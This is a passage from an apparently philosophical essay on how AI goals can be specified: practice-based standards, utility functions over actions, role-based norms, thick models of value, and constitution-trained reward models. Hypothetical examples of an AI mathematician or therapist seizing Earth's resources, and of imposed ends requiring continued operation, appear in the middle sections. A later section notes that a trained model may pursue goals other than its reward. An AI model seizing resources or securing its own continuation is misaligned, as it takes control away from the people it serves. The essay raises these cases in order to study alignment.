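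A full specification of an agent like this would have to cover which actions belong to the practice, what the practice's standards are and, hardest of all, how those standards change. Tao says that what counts as good mathematics should depend on the state of the field, and that mathematicians should keep debating it. Nobody in 1700 could have written down the standards of proof that mathematicians accepted in 1900. Tenenbaum's writer settles what her book must be like by writing it, and the many people in a practice settle its standards in a similar way over centuries.

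### A utility function over ways of acting

A defender of objective functions can answer that Grietzer has only described an unusual utility function, which scores how people act as well as what results. Grietzer concedes in a note that a utility function can represent such an agent, though he thinks it would look unnatural. He even offers a formula for qualities that apply in every area of life, such as honesty and kindness. Let x(a) be how honest an action a is, and let X be the total honesty of everything the agent does later. The agent chooses the action with the highest

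V(a) = f(x(a)) + g(E[X | a]),

where f and g are both bounded and g has the narrower range.

Suppose f assigns 10 to a frank answer, 8 to a guarded but truthful one and 0 to a lie, while g, the score for later honesty, ranges from 0 to 4. A lie then totals at most 4, so no amount of later honesty can make it beat a truthful answer, which totals at least 8. But a guarded answer can beat a frank one if it does much more for the agent's later honesty. For example, a guarded answer with a g of 4 totals 12, while a frank answer with a g of 1 totals 11.

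This is less of a concession to the defender than it looks, because the formula is not an ordinary utility function over histories. It applies g to an average over possible futures, like the outer functions that Subramani and colleagues studied, and scores for individual histories cannot in general reproduce such a ranking. More importantly, the action that gets special treatment changes as time passes. Suppose a saleswoman can avoid telling five lies later in the week by telling one on Tuesday. On Monday, all six possible lies are in the future, so she prefers the plan with only one. On Tuesday, the single lie is her present action, so she refuses to tell it, and her ranking has reversed even though she has learned nothing new.

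The defender would therefore need a different function for each day, or the trivial one that gives a score of 1 to whatever the saleswoman does. The reversal is also awkward for Grietzer, because on Monday his agent has a reason to arrange, by honest means, that she will have to lie on Tuesday.

The defender faces another difficulty because a function over all histories must assign values to cases that never come up in any practice. Suppose Aristotle's work is the greatest achievement in philosophy. The defender must then say whether it would be best to fill the universe with copies of ancient Greece, or whether copies count for less. Grietzer thinks any answer would be arbitrary. A philosopher trying to write a good paper never needs an answer, because she only has to compare ways her own work might affect the subject. If Grietzer is right, the specification claim fails for her, since her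 standards do not determine most of the numbers the function assigns.

His opening claim is still too strong. An end can be a standard or an activity, so doing mathematics well is itself an end. His arguments support the narrower view that people can do mathematics without having in mind some final result that it serves. They count mainly against the identity claim and do not refute the representation claim, as he concedes in his note.

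### Where a practice stops

It is unclear whether a mathematician is doing mathematics when she takes a bus to her office or buys amphetamines to work longer. The same is true of an AI mathematician when it opens a programming tool, searches for papers or turns the whole Earth into computers. Grietzer thinks mathematics has natural boundaries that exclude the last of these, but accepts that they are hard to draw. He suggests that separate *support practices*, such as coaching, teaching or building offices, should supply what a practice needs from outside.

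Support practices have the same problem. Grietzer imagines an AI marriage therapist on Mars that looks after one couple admirably and takes over the Earth's resources to do it even better. He answers that agents should carry on every practice kindly, honestly and peacefully. On this account, an AI mathematician's safety depends much more on these virtues than on its devotion to mathematics. Anyone specifying such an agent's ends would have to state what kindness requires in new cases.

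Some practices are also bad. In a feud between two families, a skilful act of revenge reliably provokes further acts of revenge, and each takes courage and loyalty, which people already admire. The feud therefore seems to meet the material efficacy condition. Grietzer can condemn it as unkind, but that again means relying on the virtues to decide. The account also gives Vera little help in choosing between poetry and dentistry. On this account, she should write poems with a poet's care or treat patients as a good dentist would, but she could do either honestly and kindly.

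Some readers of the essay doubt that it applies to machines. If a machine's natural activity is to optimise, the slogan becomes "optimise optimisation optimally", which rules nothing out. If machines have other excellences, someone has to say what they are and why they would agree with human virtues. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) gives this doubt a basis in Aristotle, who held that an acorn grows into an oak because of a principle within it, whereas a bed is for sleeping on only because people make and use it for that. Fourie groups AI systems with the bed because designers, training and users impose ends on them from outside. He adds that pursuing an imposed end for long enough makes other things necessary, such as resources and continued operation.

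But people, too, first get the standards of mathematics from outside, when teachers impose them on children. Some of those children eventually judge by the standards themselves. AI systems already take part in proof and discovery. To belong to the practice of mathematics in Grietzer's sense, they would also have to judge which results are worth building on, and revise that judgement as the field develops. The fact that someone made them does not obviously prevent them from doing so.

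Grietzer is optimistic because he thinks such an agent should be stable during training. He contrasts it with a government that founds a secret police to kill enemies of democracy and increases the police's budget whenever they report finding some. The police may grow until they distort the policy they were meant to serve. An agent that promotes democracy democratically strengthens only habits it wants to have. The comparison is persuasive about governments, but Grietzer reports no experiment in which such training kept a model honest or kind.

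### Roles and reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want standards to replace preferences, but they start from social roles. They argue that people's preferences change with context and depend on reasons, and that expected utility theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable. They conclude that developers should align an AI system with the standards for its role. A system with a narrow task would follow the standards for that task, and a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. A good tutor, for example, sometimes gives a hint to a student who would prefer the answer.

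On this view, everyone whom the system affects should help negotiate its standards. This avoids a weakness in Grietzer's account, under which the people who carry on a practice might develop standards that harm everyone else. The feuding families would have to answer to their neighbours. But negotiation may leave a standard vague or unsettled, and a general assistant receives requests that nobody discussed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their arguments as a research agenda and do not claim that any one is decisive.

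Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) asked in *Full-Stack Alignment* what form such standards should take so that both machines and institutions could use them. A ranking of a man's preferences can show that he puts his career ahead of his relationships, but not whether he is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. It also leaves out how his values support each other. He may value honesty because it makes trust possible, and his health because he wants to be there for his children. Without these reasons, the ranking doesn't indicate what he should do if his circumstances change.

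Written principles have a different weakness. A text can contain anything, including political slogans, and it need not show which statements express values or how they are connected. Edelman and colleagues mention automated moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs. They propose "thick models of value", which would restrict what can count as a value, much as grammar restricts what can count as a sentence but leaves people free to choose what to say. An assistant with such a model might work out that a user who asks about her health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life.

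They accept that this work is still mostly theoretical. They also say that preferences could encode reasons only with an impractically large set of states, which is consistent with the representation claim but makes the specification claim harder to defend. But their approach requires somebody to decide that love is a value and a craving is not. An observer who infers ends from behaviour has to make the same kind of assumption.

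### Written aims and numerical scores

AI developers now state in prose what their models should aim at. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models mostly explains how the company hopes Claude will weigh competing considerations, and adds a short list of things Claude must never do. Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 puts human control above finishing a task, and requires a model to fail rather than work around the rules. Much of this guidance concerns how a model should act, as Grietzer recommends. Neither document is an objective function, though training still uses numbers.

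Suppose a woman asks a model whether her novel is ready to send to publishers, and the novel is dull. Written principles of honesty and kindness specify the standards for a good answer, and perhaps the reasons for them, but not exactly how blunt to be. To train a model on such principles, developers can have people or another model compare possible answers. In constitutional AI, a model judges which of two answers better fits the principles, and developers train a second model on these judgements to score answers. It might give a frank and tactful answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.3. Training then makes answers like the first more likely.

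This scoring model is a full objective function because it gives a number to any answer, including answers that nobody has considered. It determines how blunt to be, at least for training. But a score of 0.8 does not show whether the answer scored well for its honesty, its tact or its length. If the judges tend to prefer long answers, the scores will reward length even though the document never mentions it.

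Neither the document nor the scores determine what the trained model will pursue. *Math for AI safety* warns that a model trained on a reward often does not adopt that reward as its goal, especially in situations unlike those in training. The scores influence how the model changes during training, but the model normally answers users without using the scores. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training when it published it, so the draft then specified only what the company wanted.

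A trained model also has another kind of complete formal description. Anyone who has its weights, the numbers that training adjusted, can calculate the probability of every answer it might give to the woman with the novel. But the weights do not list the model's ends, so someone who wants to know whether it is trying to help her or only to please her has to infer this from its behaviour and internal activity.
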